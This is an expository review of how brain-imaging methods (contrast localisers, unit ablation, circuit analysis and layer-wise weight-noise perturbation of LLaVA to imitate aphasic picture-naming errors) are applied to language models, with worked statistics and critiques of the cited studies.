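Researchers can copy an imaging experiment almost directly inside a language model. They give the model two kinds of text, record the activation of every unit for each kind, and subtract one set of activations from the other. A unit is one number in the vector that a layer outputs, and its value is exact, unlike the signal from a voxel.

In *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*, Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023) used the alternating block design of early fMRI studies. They gave Galactica-125M, a small model from Facebook, ten blocks of prompts on a topic such as pathology, interleaved with eleven blocks on other topics. For each token the model generated, they saved 259,744 values from its layers. They then fitted a linear model to each value over time, with a baseline and a predictor that was 1 during blocks on the topic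 and 0 otherwise.

Each topic activated its own set of values, and the sets for pathology and medical imaging overlapped most. The sets were stable enough to identify the topic in a held-out run. But the study measured only activity. Prompts about pathology contain different words from other prompts, so some values would differ whether or not the model needed them to respond.

### Finding units that prefer sentences

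Neuroscientists often begin a study with a localiser, a short standard contrast that finds a particular region in each participant. To find the brain's language areas, they subtract the response to strings of nonwords from the response to sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied this localiser to 18 language models. They took 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 nonwords from the brain studies, and recorded each unit's activation at the last token.

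LLaMA-3-8B, for example, has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 units in total. For each unit, the researchers calculated Welch's t-statistic, which compares two groups without assuming that they vary equally:

t = (mean_S − mean_N) / √(s_S²/n_S + s_N²/n_N).

Here S stands for sentences, N for nonwords, s for the standard deviation and n for the number of stimuli. Suppose a unit averages 3.0 for sentences and 2.7 for nonwords, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. With 240 stimuli of each kind, t is about 3.3, but with 10 of each it is only about 0.7. The researchers ranked all the units by t and called the top 1% the model's language network, about 1,310 units in LLaMA-3-8B.

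The observations in this t-test are texts, so the test shows whether one unit in one model responds consistently across texts. In a group brain map, the observations are people.

The selected units responded most to new sentences, and more to sentences than to equations, computer code or random characters. Small sets of these units also predicted the brain's responses to sentences better than random units did, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers used 1% of all units.

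The top 1% of units could come from anywhere in the model, but the language units clustered in particular layers. This pattern stayed similar after instruction tuning. Units selected for social reasoning were more scattered, perhaps because that localiser had few stimuli.

Such clusters are hard to interpret because what one layer adds to the residual stream can persist through later layers. If layer 10 of a 32-layer model makes one position in the vector selective and no later layer changes it, the analysis will count 23 selective units, although only layer 10 made the position selective. A cluster in the late layers may therefore result from a much earlier layer.

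### From selectivity to need

A selective unit may not be necessary to the model, just as the information that a probe finds may not be. The map may also omit a unit that is essential for processing any text, because the subtraction removes units that respond equally to sentences and nonwords.

To test whether the models depended on their language units, AlKhamissi and colleagues set those units' activations to zero in ten models. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of units chosen at random from the rest of each model, and averaged the results of three such draws. They tested the models on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which test grammar, and on GLUE, which tests language understanding more broadly. The table averages their published scores across the ten models.

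| Test | Intact model | Without the top 1% of language units | Without a random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 80.8 | 34.4 | 78.0 |
| BLiMP | 82.7 | 58.7 | 80.8 |
| GLUE | 56.5 | 41.3 | 54.0 |

A model that guesses would score 50 on BLiMP, because each item compares the probabilities the model gives to two sentences. Several models fell close to that level. The damage was also obvious in ordinary text. Without its language units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", but it completed the phrase correctly when random units were removed instead.

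These results show that the selected units matter far more than typical units, but they are weaker evidence that the units are specialised for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails at any task presented in words. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic or reason about other people's beliefs. It is hard to test whether a model likewise keeps other abilities without its language units when it receives every task as text.

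In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) object that the damage may have little to do with language. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Selecting units by large differences may pick out these outliers, and setting them to zero gives later layers an input unlike any in training. Random draws would mostly miss such units, so the random control doesn't rule out this explanation. The problem could also vary between models. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

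The objection is only partly convincing, because large activations alone can't put a unit in the top 1%. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 also multiplies their standard deviation by 20, so t stays the same. An outlier could still be in the top 1% if it happened to respond differently to sentences and nonwords, and removing it would then do disproportionate damage.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested for both problems in a related study, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They subtracted activations for ungrammatical sentences from activations for grammatical ones, separately for 67 points of English grammar in seven models. When they split the sentences for one point of grammar in half, the units selected from the two halves overlapped by 63–95%. When they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical",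 the overlap fell to about 1%, whereas units selected merely because of the size of their activations should have kept appearing.

Removing the selected 1% of units reduced accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. Replacing the selected units' activations with an average value instead of zero also reduced accuracy more than doing the same to random units. This supports the general method, but the study used a different contrast from AlKhamissi and colleagues, so it doesn't establish what happened in their experiment.

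### Reasoning and social tasks

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localisers for two other brain networks. The multiple demand network responds more as tasks get harder, so they subtracted the activations for easy sums from those for hard ones. The theory of mind network responds when people think about what others believe, so they compared ten stories about someone with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Both kinds of story involve outdated information, but only the false-belief stories require reasoning about a mind.

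They removed the top 1% of units for each network from ten models that developers had trained to follow instructions. The expected pattern of damage appeared in only three models for reasoning and four for theory of mind. Some of the individual results show how much the random control matters:

| Model and test | Intact model | Without the selected 1% | Without a random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini, mathematics | 40.3 | 32.1 | 41.6 |
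| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 48.8 | 39.8 | 39.4 |
| Mistral-7B, false beliefs | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, false beliefs | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 |

Perturbing the selected units in Qwen2.5-3B lowered its mathematics score by nine points, but perturbing random units lowered it just as much and lowered its false-belief score far more. Without this control, the nine-point loss would look like evidence for a reasoning network.

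A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), had even less success. Across 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, removing the selected units did not reduce performance significantly more than removing control units. Removing units selected by the arithmetic localiser impaired theory of mind more than removing units selected by the theory of mind localiser.

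One of their controls is questionable, though. They removed the units with the lowest t-values, describing them as the least involved in the task, and found that this hurt performance on mathematics more than removing the top units. But an uninvolved unit would have a t-value near zero. The lowest t-values are negative and belong to units that respond more strongly to easy sums than to hard ones, and such units could well be useful for mathematics.

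Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, chose their control units in this way, taking those with the smallest t in either direction. They wanted to know whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony. They used 100 stories per condition instead of ten. GPT-5 wrote the stories, based on stimuli from brain studies, in four sets about false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral intent.

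Some of the new controls were very close to the target. In one pair, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he ends up with. Both questions use the same story, so its wording can't explain a difference in activation.

From the four sets, the researchers built eight localisers. Some pooled all the target stories and all the control stories. Others used a conjunction, which compares every target condition with every control condition and keeps the smallest result:

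m = min over j, k of t(target j, control k).

Suppose a unit has a t-value of 5 when the control is a story about an outdated photograph but 0.4 when the control is a description of a person. The unit probably responds to people rather than to beliefs. Pooling the controls might hide this, but the conjunction gives the unit a score of 0.4.

The researchers then removed the selected units from 20 models. Across all models and localisers, this lowered performance on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than removing control units did. They consider this suggestive evidence that the two abilities share units. However, the difference from the control was small. On the scale of their statistical model, theory of mind performance fell by 0.25, only 0.06 more than with the control units, so most of the drop was apparently not specific to the selected units.

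The researchers also could not establish that pragmatics suffered more than general language ability, as would be expected if the units were specialised. Removing units from the belief and game localisers also harmed the models' ability to track objects in a text. Stories about false beliefs usually involve an object that someone has moved, so the shared units may partly serve to track objects.

### How the contrast and the threshold shape the map

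A localiser finds units that distinguish its target from its control, and naming the resulting "network" after one function can easily overstate what was found. Sentences differ from strings of nonwords in grammar, meaning and familiarity, so AlKhamissi and colleagues' language network could contain units for any of these. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used narrower contrasts, and no unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 points of grammar, although different kinds of agreement, such as "the keys are" and "these keys", shared many units. When the researchers changed the meaning of sentences but kept them grammatical, about 13% of the units they found were also agreement units, so even the agreement contrasts did not isolate grammar completely.

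Two localisers for the same ability can also produce different maps. Tsvilodub and colleagues' communication stories selected units mainly in the last layers, while their false-belief stories selected units from the middle onwards. Only the false-belief and game localisers found units whose removal did more damage than the control. The communication localiser did not, which is puzzling because it seems the most relevant to pragmatics.

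The threshold matters because taking the top 1% of units always produces a "network", even if none exists. Suppose a localiser has ten stories of each kind and no unit truly distinguishes them. About 1% of units would still have a t above 2.6 by chance. In a model with 131,072 units, that is roughly 1,300 units, as many as the top 1% contains. Tsvilodub and colleagues avoided this by first requiring each unit to be significant after a correction for the number of tests. They took the top 1% only if more than 1% passed, and for some localisers fewer did.

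Even when the units really are selective, the number removed can change the conclusion. When AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the top 0.125% of language units from LLaMA-3.1-8B, its average score on the three language tests fell by less than 2 points. When they removed 1%, it fell by 21 points. In Gemma-2B, the top 0.125% was only 46 units, but removing them lowered the average score by 24 points. A researcher who tested only the smaller percentage might have concluded that Gemma-2B had a language network and LLaMA-3.1-8B didn't.

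The results also depend on the measure used to rank units. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to English or Chinese in 17 models, scoring each neuron by its activation and its estimated effect on the output. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but the English neurons were less reliable. A different measure of importance reversed this asymmetry.

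### Circuits instead of selective units

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead of ranking units by selectivity. A circuit is the smallest part of a model that can perform a task more or less on its own. They mainly described circuits as sets of connections between attention heads (the separate parts of an attention block) and MLPs. They compared two kinds of task in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Formal tasks, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", test the form of language. Functional tasks, such as recalling that Paris is the capital of France, test what people use language for.

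This method has a subtraction in it as well. Each input has a partner that should produce a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The researchers ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the activations outside a candidate circuit with those from the partner. If the circuit contained everything that mattered, the model should still choose "are". They measured this as faithfulness:

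F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅).

Here m is the intact model's score on the original input, m_∅ is its score on the partner, and m_C is its score with only the circuit intact. The score might be the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular verbs. If m = 0.8, m_∅ = −0.7 and m_C = 0.6, then F = 1.3/1.5, or about 0.87. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The circuits contained between 0.4% and 4.8% of a model's connections on average.

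Circuits for different formal tasks had little overlap, though they should largely coincide if models had a single language network like the one neuroscientists describe. The researchers measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number in either. The median was 0.15 for two formal tasks and 0.11 for a formal and a functional task. Two circuits of 100 connections each have an overlap of 0.11 if they share 20.

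The groups separated more clearly when the researchers tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between two formal tasks, compared with 0.01 or 0.05 between a formal and a functional task, depending on which kind of task the circuit came from. A typical formal circuit was therefore still poor at other formal tasks, but a clustering analysis grouped all five formal tasks together. The separation was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections. They suggest that formal tasks share a pool of mechanisms, though each task may not need all of them.

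This doesn't directly contradict the language network of AlKhamissi and colleagues, because a localiser subtracts whatever sentences and nonwords have in common, while a circuit must include everything a task needs. Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found included all of the model's MLPs. Perturbing any layer could therefore disturb many tasks, which makes it harder to show that a layer is specialised.

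### Scattered units and whole layers

Mapping single units assumes that they are meaningful parts of the model. A layer's vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and each unit is one axis of that space. One could describe the same point with different axes, just as one can rotate the grid on a map without moving the towns. If the model's axes were arbitrary, a list of selective units would be too.

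de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this in 12 models. They matched each unit in one model to the most similar unit in another, then repeated the comparison after rotating the axes at random. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The difference was small but appeared in every pair of models. Single units therefore carry some meaning of their own, although much of the information is spread across many units.

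The South Carolina researchers avoid this problem by perturbing whole layers with random noise. A localiser would select the top 1% of the 204,800 units in LLaVA's language layers, which is 2,048 units that could be in any of those layers. A layer map has only 40 locations. Each value on it comes from the model's errors, so the researchers don't need a separate removal step to show that the perturbation affects behaviour.

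Perturbing a layer is also a much coarser method than using a localiser. If a layer contained equal numbers of units for meaning and for word form, perturbing it might increase both kinds of error equally, and the subtraction would show no difference. A localiser could in principle distinguish the two kinds of unit.

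## Perturbing one layer and scoring the errors

To collect the data for a layer map, researchers perturb a single layer of LLaVA, give the model the naming test and classify its answers, then repeat the procedure many times. Yang and colleagues describe the procedure most fully in their July paper, where they used it to imitate the errors of 278 people with aphasia.

### From one weight to 200,000 runs

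The researchers pick one of the 40 language layers, numbered 0 to 39, then randomly select between 10% and 100% of its units, in steps of ten percentage points. For each selected unit, they perturb all the corresponding weights in the layer's attention block and MLP. At 10%, they select 512 of the 5,120 units.

Each affected weight w becomes

w′ = w(1 + ε), with ε ~ N(0, σ²).

Each weight gets its own noise ε, a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The values of σ run from 1.1 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1.

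Suppose the draw for a weight of 0.020 falls 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. With a low σ of 0.1, ε is −0.08 and the weight shrinks slightly to 0.0184. With σ = 1.1, ε is −0.88 and the weight shrinks to 0.0024, close to zero. With σ = 2.0, ε is −1.6 and the weight becomes −0.012, so an input that used to push the result up now pushes it down.

A weight changes sign when ε is below −1, which happens with probability Φ(−1/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The noise also increases the root mean square of the weights by a factor of √(1 + σ²).

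| σ | Weights that change sign | Root mean square size, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically none | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.12 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 1.49 |
| 2.0 | 31% | 2.24 |

When σ is above 1, the standard deviation of the noise exceeds the weight itself. Even the mildest setting in the grid is therefore drastic for the weights it perturbs, and is mild overall only because it leaves 90% of the units unchanged.

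In their November paper, Yang and colleagues compare this noise to the weakened connections in Dell's theory of naming. The analogy is loose because the noise leaves the average weight unchanged and makes the weights in most layers larger.

After perturbing the layer, the July team showed the model the 158 pictures it had named correctly when intact, and scaled the results up to the test's full set of 175. They repeated this for all 4,000 combinations of 40 layers, 10 proportions and 10 noise levels. They ran each combination with 50 seeds, for a total of 200,000 runs and 31.6 million naming attempts. Each seed also fixed the choice of units.

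### Errors by dose and by depth

Yang and colleagues measured the dose as σ times the proportion of units perturbed, so perturbing half the units with σ = 1.5 gives a dose of 0.75. The model named 96.5% of the pictures correctly at the mildest dose and 0.6% at the strongest. Accuracy fell below 50% at a dose of 0.73, and neologisms (which here include nonwords) overtook correct answers at 1.21. Failures to respond peaked in between, then became less common as neologisms increased. The November paper reports an accuracy of 10–25% for the strongest setting of the same grid, which is hard to reconcile with 0.6%.

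Depth mattered as much as dose. Averaged over all doses, accuracy was 20.2% when the team perturbed layer 0 and 71.9% when they perturbed layer 39. The kinds of error differed too:

- Perturbing layers 0–9 mostly led to no response, and the model collapsed at lower doses than it did with later layers.
- Semantic errors came mainly from layers 17–29.
- Mixed errors came from a broad range, roughly layers 5–33.
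- The last layers, from about 28 on, tolerated moderate noise well but produced many neologisms at high noise.

One likely reason for the difference in accuracy is that a disturbance in layer 0 passes through 39 more layers, whereas a disturbance in layer 39 goes almost directly to the output. The same σ and proportion therefore amount to a more severe perturbation early in the model, and layer 0 need not contribute more to naming than layer 39. Since severity also changes the mix of errors, comparing two layers at the same σ and proportion confounds the perturbation's location with its severity.

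The group's own studies differ on where each type of error arises. In February, Fridriksson and colleagues reported that the first five layers were unusually robust, the opposite of the July result, and that semantic errors peaked at around layers 8–20. Their grid included much weaker noise, which may explain some of the difference. *Replicating Aphasic Picture Naming in Large Language Models* (Desai, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a conference poster on an earlier version of the experiment, located semantic errors in layers 17–29, as the July paper does, but traced neologisms mainly to layers 9–21. The poster counted nonwords separately and the July paper did not, so part of the disagreement could come from the scoring.

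### The shortage of formal errors

The perturbed model rarely produced formal errors, which are real words that resemble the target only in sound. They never exceeded about 3.5% of responses when averaged over layers, but reached 8.4% at the most susceptible layer. The average patient in the July study made formal errors on 11.6% of pictures, and patients whose main type of error was formal made them on 38%.

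Yang and colleagues attribute the shortage to how the model finds words. A human speaker's vocabulary is organised partly by sound, so someone naming a butterfly can slip to a neighbouring word and say "buttercup". LLaVA's vocabulary is not organised this way, so a perturbed model is more likely to produce a non-word that preserves part of the target.

This makes nonwords important for a layer map. If only formal errors counted as phonemic, many layers would have few phonemic errors, and a handful of misclassified responses could change the result.

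### Matching the model to 278 patients

For each patient, the July team looked for a condition that gave a similar profile of errors. They counted a category as matched if the model's count was within two test-retest standard deviations of the patient's, and estimated those deviations from 156 people who took the test twice. For 97.8% of patients, they found a condition that matched at least six of the seven categories, and for 79.5% they found one that matched all seven. Of the six patients with fewer than six matched categories, four made mostly formal errors.

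These rates overstate how well the models match patients, because the team searched 200,000 runs for each patient and kept the best seed. When they took the median over the 50 seeds of the chosen condition, only 55.8% of patients still matched in six categories. The tolerance was also wide for some errors. For neologisms it was about 23 responses, but the average patient produced only 14, so a model that produced none would still match that patient on neologisms.

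To estimate how often matches occur by chance, Yang and colleagues drew five of the model's conditions at random. For 34.9% of patients, one of the five matched at least six categories. When they used five synthetic profiles instead, the rate was 25.8%. They conclude that the model reproduces how errors occur together in patients, not just how common each one is. However, in the main text they describe the synthetic profiles as having no correlation between categories, while in the supplement they write that the profiles preserved it. The difference between the two rates is therefore hard to interpret.

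Very different perturbations could match the same patient. For example, one patient's profile fitted both a weak perturbation of layer 10 and a stronger one of layer 34, which is consistent with how hard it was to recover the layer from the errors.

### Other ways to perturb a layer

Noise is only one option. The alternatives differ in what they leave intact.

| Perturbation | What it does | What it leaves intact |
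|---|---|---|
| Weight noise | Multiplies the chosen weights by random factors | The average value of each weight across seeds, and a distorted version of the layer's computation |
| Zeroing | Sets the chosen weights or activations to zero | The units that the researcher didn't choose |
| Random masking (dropout) | Zeroes a random set of units, usually a new set on each pass | Every unit on some passes |
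| Mean replacement | Replaces an activation with its average over many inputs | The activation's usual level, but not its differences between inputs |
| Skipping a layer | Passes the layer's input straight to the next layer | Everything that earlier layers added to the residual stream |

Suppose a layer normally adds 5.2 to one position of the residual stream for a picture of a sheep and 4.8 for a picture of a ghost. Zeroing that activation removes the difference between the pictures, but it also removes the usual level of about 5, which later layers may rely on for every picture. Mean replacement sets both values to 5.0, so it removes only the difference. Skipping the layer has the same effect as zeroing its whole output. Weight noise might change the two values to 9.1 and −2.3, so the layer still responds differently to the two pictures, but in a way that later layers can no longer use.

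The November paper argues for using noise because its strength can be adjusted more finely. It says that zeroing activations tends to cause catastrophic failure and that dropout has erratic effects. This argument isn't decisive, since a researcher can also vary how many units to zero.

The July team compared methods directly, using an earlier group of 81 patients. They tested noise, "ablation" and "zero perturbation", the last two of which silence the chosen units completely.

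| | Noise | Ablation | Zero perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Patients matched in at least six categories | 80.7% | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| Patients matched in all seven | 36.5% | 26.5% | 6.7% |

Yang and colleagues describe the difference between ablation and zero perturbation as mainly computational, yet one gave four times as many perfect matches as the other. The implementation details may matter more than this description suggests.

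They chose noise largely because it reproduced patients' errors best. That is a sensible criterion for a model of aphasia, but it is less relevant to learning what a layer does. For that, it would be useful to know whether the same layers stand out under each method, and the comparison covers only how well each method matched the patients.

### A missing function or an unfamiliar state?

During training, each layer adapts to the inputs it receives from earlier layers, so perturbing one layer gives the later ones inputs unlike any they received in training. They still produce an output, but it may have little to do with the perturbed layer's function. If noise in layer 12 makes LLaVA call a sheep a goat, layer 12 may normally help to tell the two animals apart. Or the layer may have nothing to do with animals, and the noise may have pushed the residual stream into a region where later layers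 produce errors. Hanna and colleagues raised the same problem about setting language units to zero.

The objection is strongest for severe perturbations. Fridriksson and colleagues suggest that when a heavily perturbed model gives no response, the whole process of generating text may have broken down. A patient who gives no response, by contrast, may be fully engaged with the task but unable to find the word.

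Evidence from the November paper gives the objection some force at lower doses too. For each response, the researchers took the ten highest token probabilities at the first step and calculated their flatness, which is the geometric mean divided by the arithmetic mean:

flatness = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀)^(1/10) / [(p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) / 10].

Flatness is 1 if all the probabilities are equal and approaches 0 if one token dominates. With only two tokens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a flatness of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Average flatness rose from 0.27 for correct answers to 0.39 for semantic errors, 0.65 for formal errors, 0.75 for nonwords and 0.83 for neologisms.

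Errors followed the same sequence along this scale whether the perturbed layer was early, in the middle or late. The layer mainly determined how flat the distribution became, and the type of error varied with the flatness. Much of the difference between layers could therefore be a difference in how disturbed the output is. There may still be smaller differences between layers at the same flatness, and a subtraction would need to find those to support a claim about specialisation.

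One of several replies to the objection is that accuracy declines smoothly as the dose rises. At low doses, the model names most pictures correctly and makes occasional, recognisable mistakes, so a sudden breakdown is an unlikely explanation for those mistakes. This doesn't show that they come from a missing function, because a general disturbance would also grow with the dose.

Another reply is to use random controls, as the localiser studies did, since a general disturbance should do as much harm when random units are perturbed as when selected ones are. The July team tested this with 20 seeds. They recorded the activations for each of the 175 pictures, ranked units by how differently they responded to different pictures, and perturbed the top-ranked ones. Perturbing these units matched 58.3% of patients in at least six categories, compared with 59.4% for random units. The best condition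 was identical for 264 of the 278 patients.

The result doesn't help answer the objection, because the selected units turned out to be no more important than random ones. The test is also weak, because when the researchers perturb 70% of a layer, a random set contains about 70% of the selected units, and at 100% the two sets are the same. It also compares units within a layer, whereas a layer map compares layers.

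Agreement between several types of perturbation would be more convincing than a result from one. Weight noise, mean replacement and skipping a layer each disturb the later layers in a different way. If all three raised phonemic errors at the same layers, the result would be unlikely to be an accident of one method. Another useful control would be to add random noise of the same size to the residual stream at the same depth, without changing the weights. If this produced the same errors, they would not depend on the perturbed layer's own computation.

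### How scoring affects the result

Because 37 million responses were too many to score by hand, Yang and colleagues trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to classify them, using 3,160 responses that experts had labelled. Its inputs were the target, the response and six yes-or-no features, such as whether the two share a first sound and whether the response is in a pronunciation dictionary. Its labels matched the experts' on 89.2% of responses.

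The table gives the classifier's F1 score for each category. F1 combines the share of the classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The next column gives the category's share of all the perturbed model's responses, including those to pictures that the intact model got wrong. The last column gives the same share for the average patient.

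| Category | F1 | Perturbed model | Average patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.99 | 39.9% | 47.3% |
| Semantic | 0.89 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Formal | 0.83 | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Nonword | 0.78 | 5.3% | 8.0%, with neologisms |
| Neologism | 0.83 | 15.9% | (in the row above) |
| Mixed | 0.82 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Unrelated | 0.84 | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| No response | 0.88 | 27.2% | 21.9% |

The classifier is least reliable for nonwords, which make up most of the model's phonemic errors. Its accuracy on new responses may also be lower than these scores. The November paper describes the test responses as separate from the training set, but they total 3,160, the size of the whole training set.

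The choice of classifier can greatly change a contrast. The team's older, rule-based classifier never recognised failures to respond and labelled most of them as unrelated errors. It put phonemic errors (formal plus nonword) 4.5 percentage points above semantic errors on the expert-labelled responses. For the same model responses, the difference was 15.3 points with the new classifier and 18.6 with the experts' own labels.

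A classifier can distort a layer map even if its error rate is the same at every layer. Suppose it labels 5% of neologisms as nonwords. If perturbing one layer produces 20 neologisms and perturbing another produces 100, the first layer gains one false phonemic error and the second gains five. Since the model makes only about four semantic errors per 175 pictures on average, four extra phonemic errors could easily make the second layer look specialised. The November team found that randomly mislabelling 15% of responses didn't change their conclusions about patients, but random mislabelling is different from consistently mistaking one category for another.

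*Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* pools nonwords with neologisms, partly because the two are hard to tell apart in heavily perturbed output. This grouping makes it impossible to calculate the sum of formal and nonword errors, so a phonemic contrast needs the classifier's original eight categories.

The boundary between nonwords and neologisms also depends on how similar to the target a nonword must be. When the July team re-scored the responses with the naming test's own broad definition of similarity and a stricter test for real words, only 63% of the formal errors still qualified. But so many neologisms became nonwords that the phonemic total rose from 2.7 million to 3.5 million. Only about a third of the nonwords preserved at least half of the target's sounds, as "sheeb" preserves two of the three in "sheep". Fridriksson and colleagues required an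 overlap of at least half, so they would have counted most of the others as neologisms.

The software that runs the test can matter even more than the scoring rules. When the November team ran the same LLaVA model through a second program, written to work with several models, the model mostly produced unrelated words. The two programs also pooled conditions differently, but a change this large means the mix of errors doesn't depend on the perturbed layer alone.

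Finally, researchers must decide which pictures and conditions to include. The July team left out the 17 pictures that the intact model got wrong, while the November team kept them. Under perturbation, the model almost never named the picture of celery correctly, and 46% of its answers were semantic errors. Many of those errors were probably not caused by the perturbation.

Fridriksson and colleagues also removed whole conditions. They dropped those with errors on fewer than 2% of pictures, those with no response on more than 95%, and those where nearly all errors were of one type. For the last rule, they used the entropy of the error profile,

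H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of each type, and removed conditions below 0.4 bits. This left about 1,987 conditions for picture naming.

Removing collapsed conditions makes sense, because a model that produces no output reveals little about semantics or word forms. But if some layers collapse more easily than others, the remaining conditions for those layers will be unusually mild, and comparisons between layers will no longer be fair. The entropy rule can also remove the selective error patterns that a search for specialised layers is meant to find. If 93% of a condition's errors were semantic and 7% were unrelated, H would be 0.37 bits and the rule would remove the condition.

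## Computing a subtraction map along the layers

Guan and colleagues turned counts of naming errors into a layer map using methods that brain imagers apply to voxels. They treated each seed as a subject and tested the difference between phonemic and semantic errors along the layers, from input to output. They used threshold-free cluster enhancement (TFCE), which raises a layer's score when its neighbours show the same effect.

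Yang and colleagues, who include all eleven of PRISM's authors, summarise the result in their November paper. In the deeper half of LLaVA, Guan and colleagues found a cluster of layers where perturbation produced reliably more phonemic than semantic errors, and the cluster reappeared in held-out splits of the data. The opposite difference, with more semantic than phonemic errors, had a consistent sign but was not statistically significant. The summary doesn't include the cluster's boundaries, the size of the effect, the number of seeds or the TFCE settings, so the steps below are the general recipe for such an analysis. The worked examples use invented numbers unless they name a source.

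### From error counts to a t-value for each layer

Let P(s, l) be the share of answers that are phonemic errors when a researcher perturbs layer l with seed s, and let S(s, l) be the share that are semantic errors. The contrast is

c(s, l) = P(s, l) − S(s, l).

In the grid of the July and November papers, each combination of layer and seed has 100 conditions (ten proportions of units times ten noise levels). With 175 pictures per condition, that makes 17,500 answers. If 1,400 of them are phonemic errors and 525 are semantic errors, the contrast is 8% − 3% = 5 percentage points.

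Averaging over the grid can hide effects that change with the dose. Fridriksson and colleagues found that semantic and unrelated errors dominated when they perturbed 30–50% of a layer's units, while failures to respond became increasingly common at 60–90%. In July, Yang and colleagues reported that as they perturbed layers 30–39 more strongly, the model moved gradually from correct answers to semantic errors and then to neologisms, which in that paper include nonwords. A late layer could therefore have a contrast of, for example, −2 points at moderate doses and +2 at high doses. If each made up half of the conditions, the average would be zero and the layer would seem to have no preference. Separate maps for weak and strong perturbations would show the change.

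A map based on shares of errors could also look quite different from one based on shares of all answers, because the error rate varies between layers. In the July data, errors made up 79.8% of answers with layer 0 perturbed and 28.1% with layer 39 perturbed. If phonemic errors were 4% of all answers in both cases, they would be 5% of the errors at layer 0 but 14% of the errors at layer 39.

Each seed now has 40 contrasts, one per layer, just as each person in an imaging study has one contrast per voxel. The t-value at each layer comes from the same formula as in imaging, with seeds in place of people.

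Seeds are the "subjects" because each one is a separate random draw. The conditions within a seed are not independent. *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, for example, perturbed the same set of units at every noise level for a given layer and proportion, so an important unit in that set affects all of those conditions. Counting a layer's 5,000 runs (50 seeds × 100 conditions) as 5,000 subjects would make a chance result look far more certain than it is.

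That study also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. The same perturbed weights therefore always give the same answer, and results vary between seeds only because the perturbations differ. One full pass through the study's 4,840 configurations took about eight days on a single GPU, though the paper gives a much higher figure, 2,400 GPU-hours, for generating the original data. At eight days per pass, 50 seeds would take one GPU more than a year, which limits how many "subjects" a layer map can have.

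The t-test compares the average contrast with zero, but a typical layer's contrast may not be zero. Suppose that, averaged over all the layers, 8% of answers are phonemic errors and 3% are semantic errors. The average contrast is then +5 points. To find layers with an unusual mix of errors, a researcher can subtract each seed's average over all 40 layers before running the test. A layer at +8 then becomes +3, and a layer at +4 becomes −1 even though it still produces more phonemic than semantic errors. The same layer can therefore be "phonemic" on the original map and "semantic" on the adjusted one, because the adjusted map shows how a layer differs from the average rather than which error it produces more often.

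### Testing forty layers at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no effect. With 40 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. This chance is called the family-wise error rate, and it must be low for a layer map to be useful. The simplest way to lower it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each layer would then need a p-value below 0.05/40 = 0.00125.

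In the November paper, Yang and colleagues tested, for each of the eight types of response, whether patients and the perturbed model produced it on the same pictures. They didn't correct for the eight tests because they had predicted the results in advance. With eight independent tests and no real effects, the family-wise error rate would be about 34%. But correction would have made no difference to six of the correlations, because the largest of their p-values was about 0.000016, or 0.00013 after multiplying by eight.

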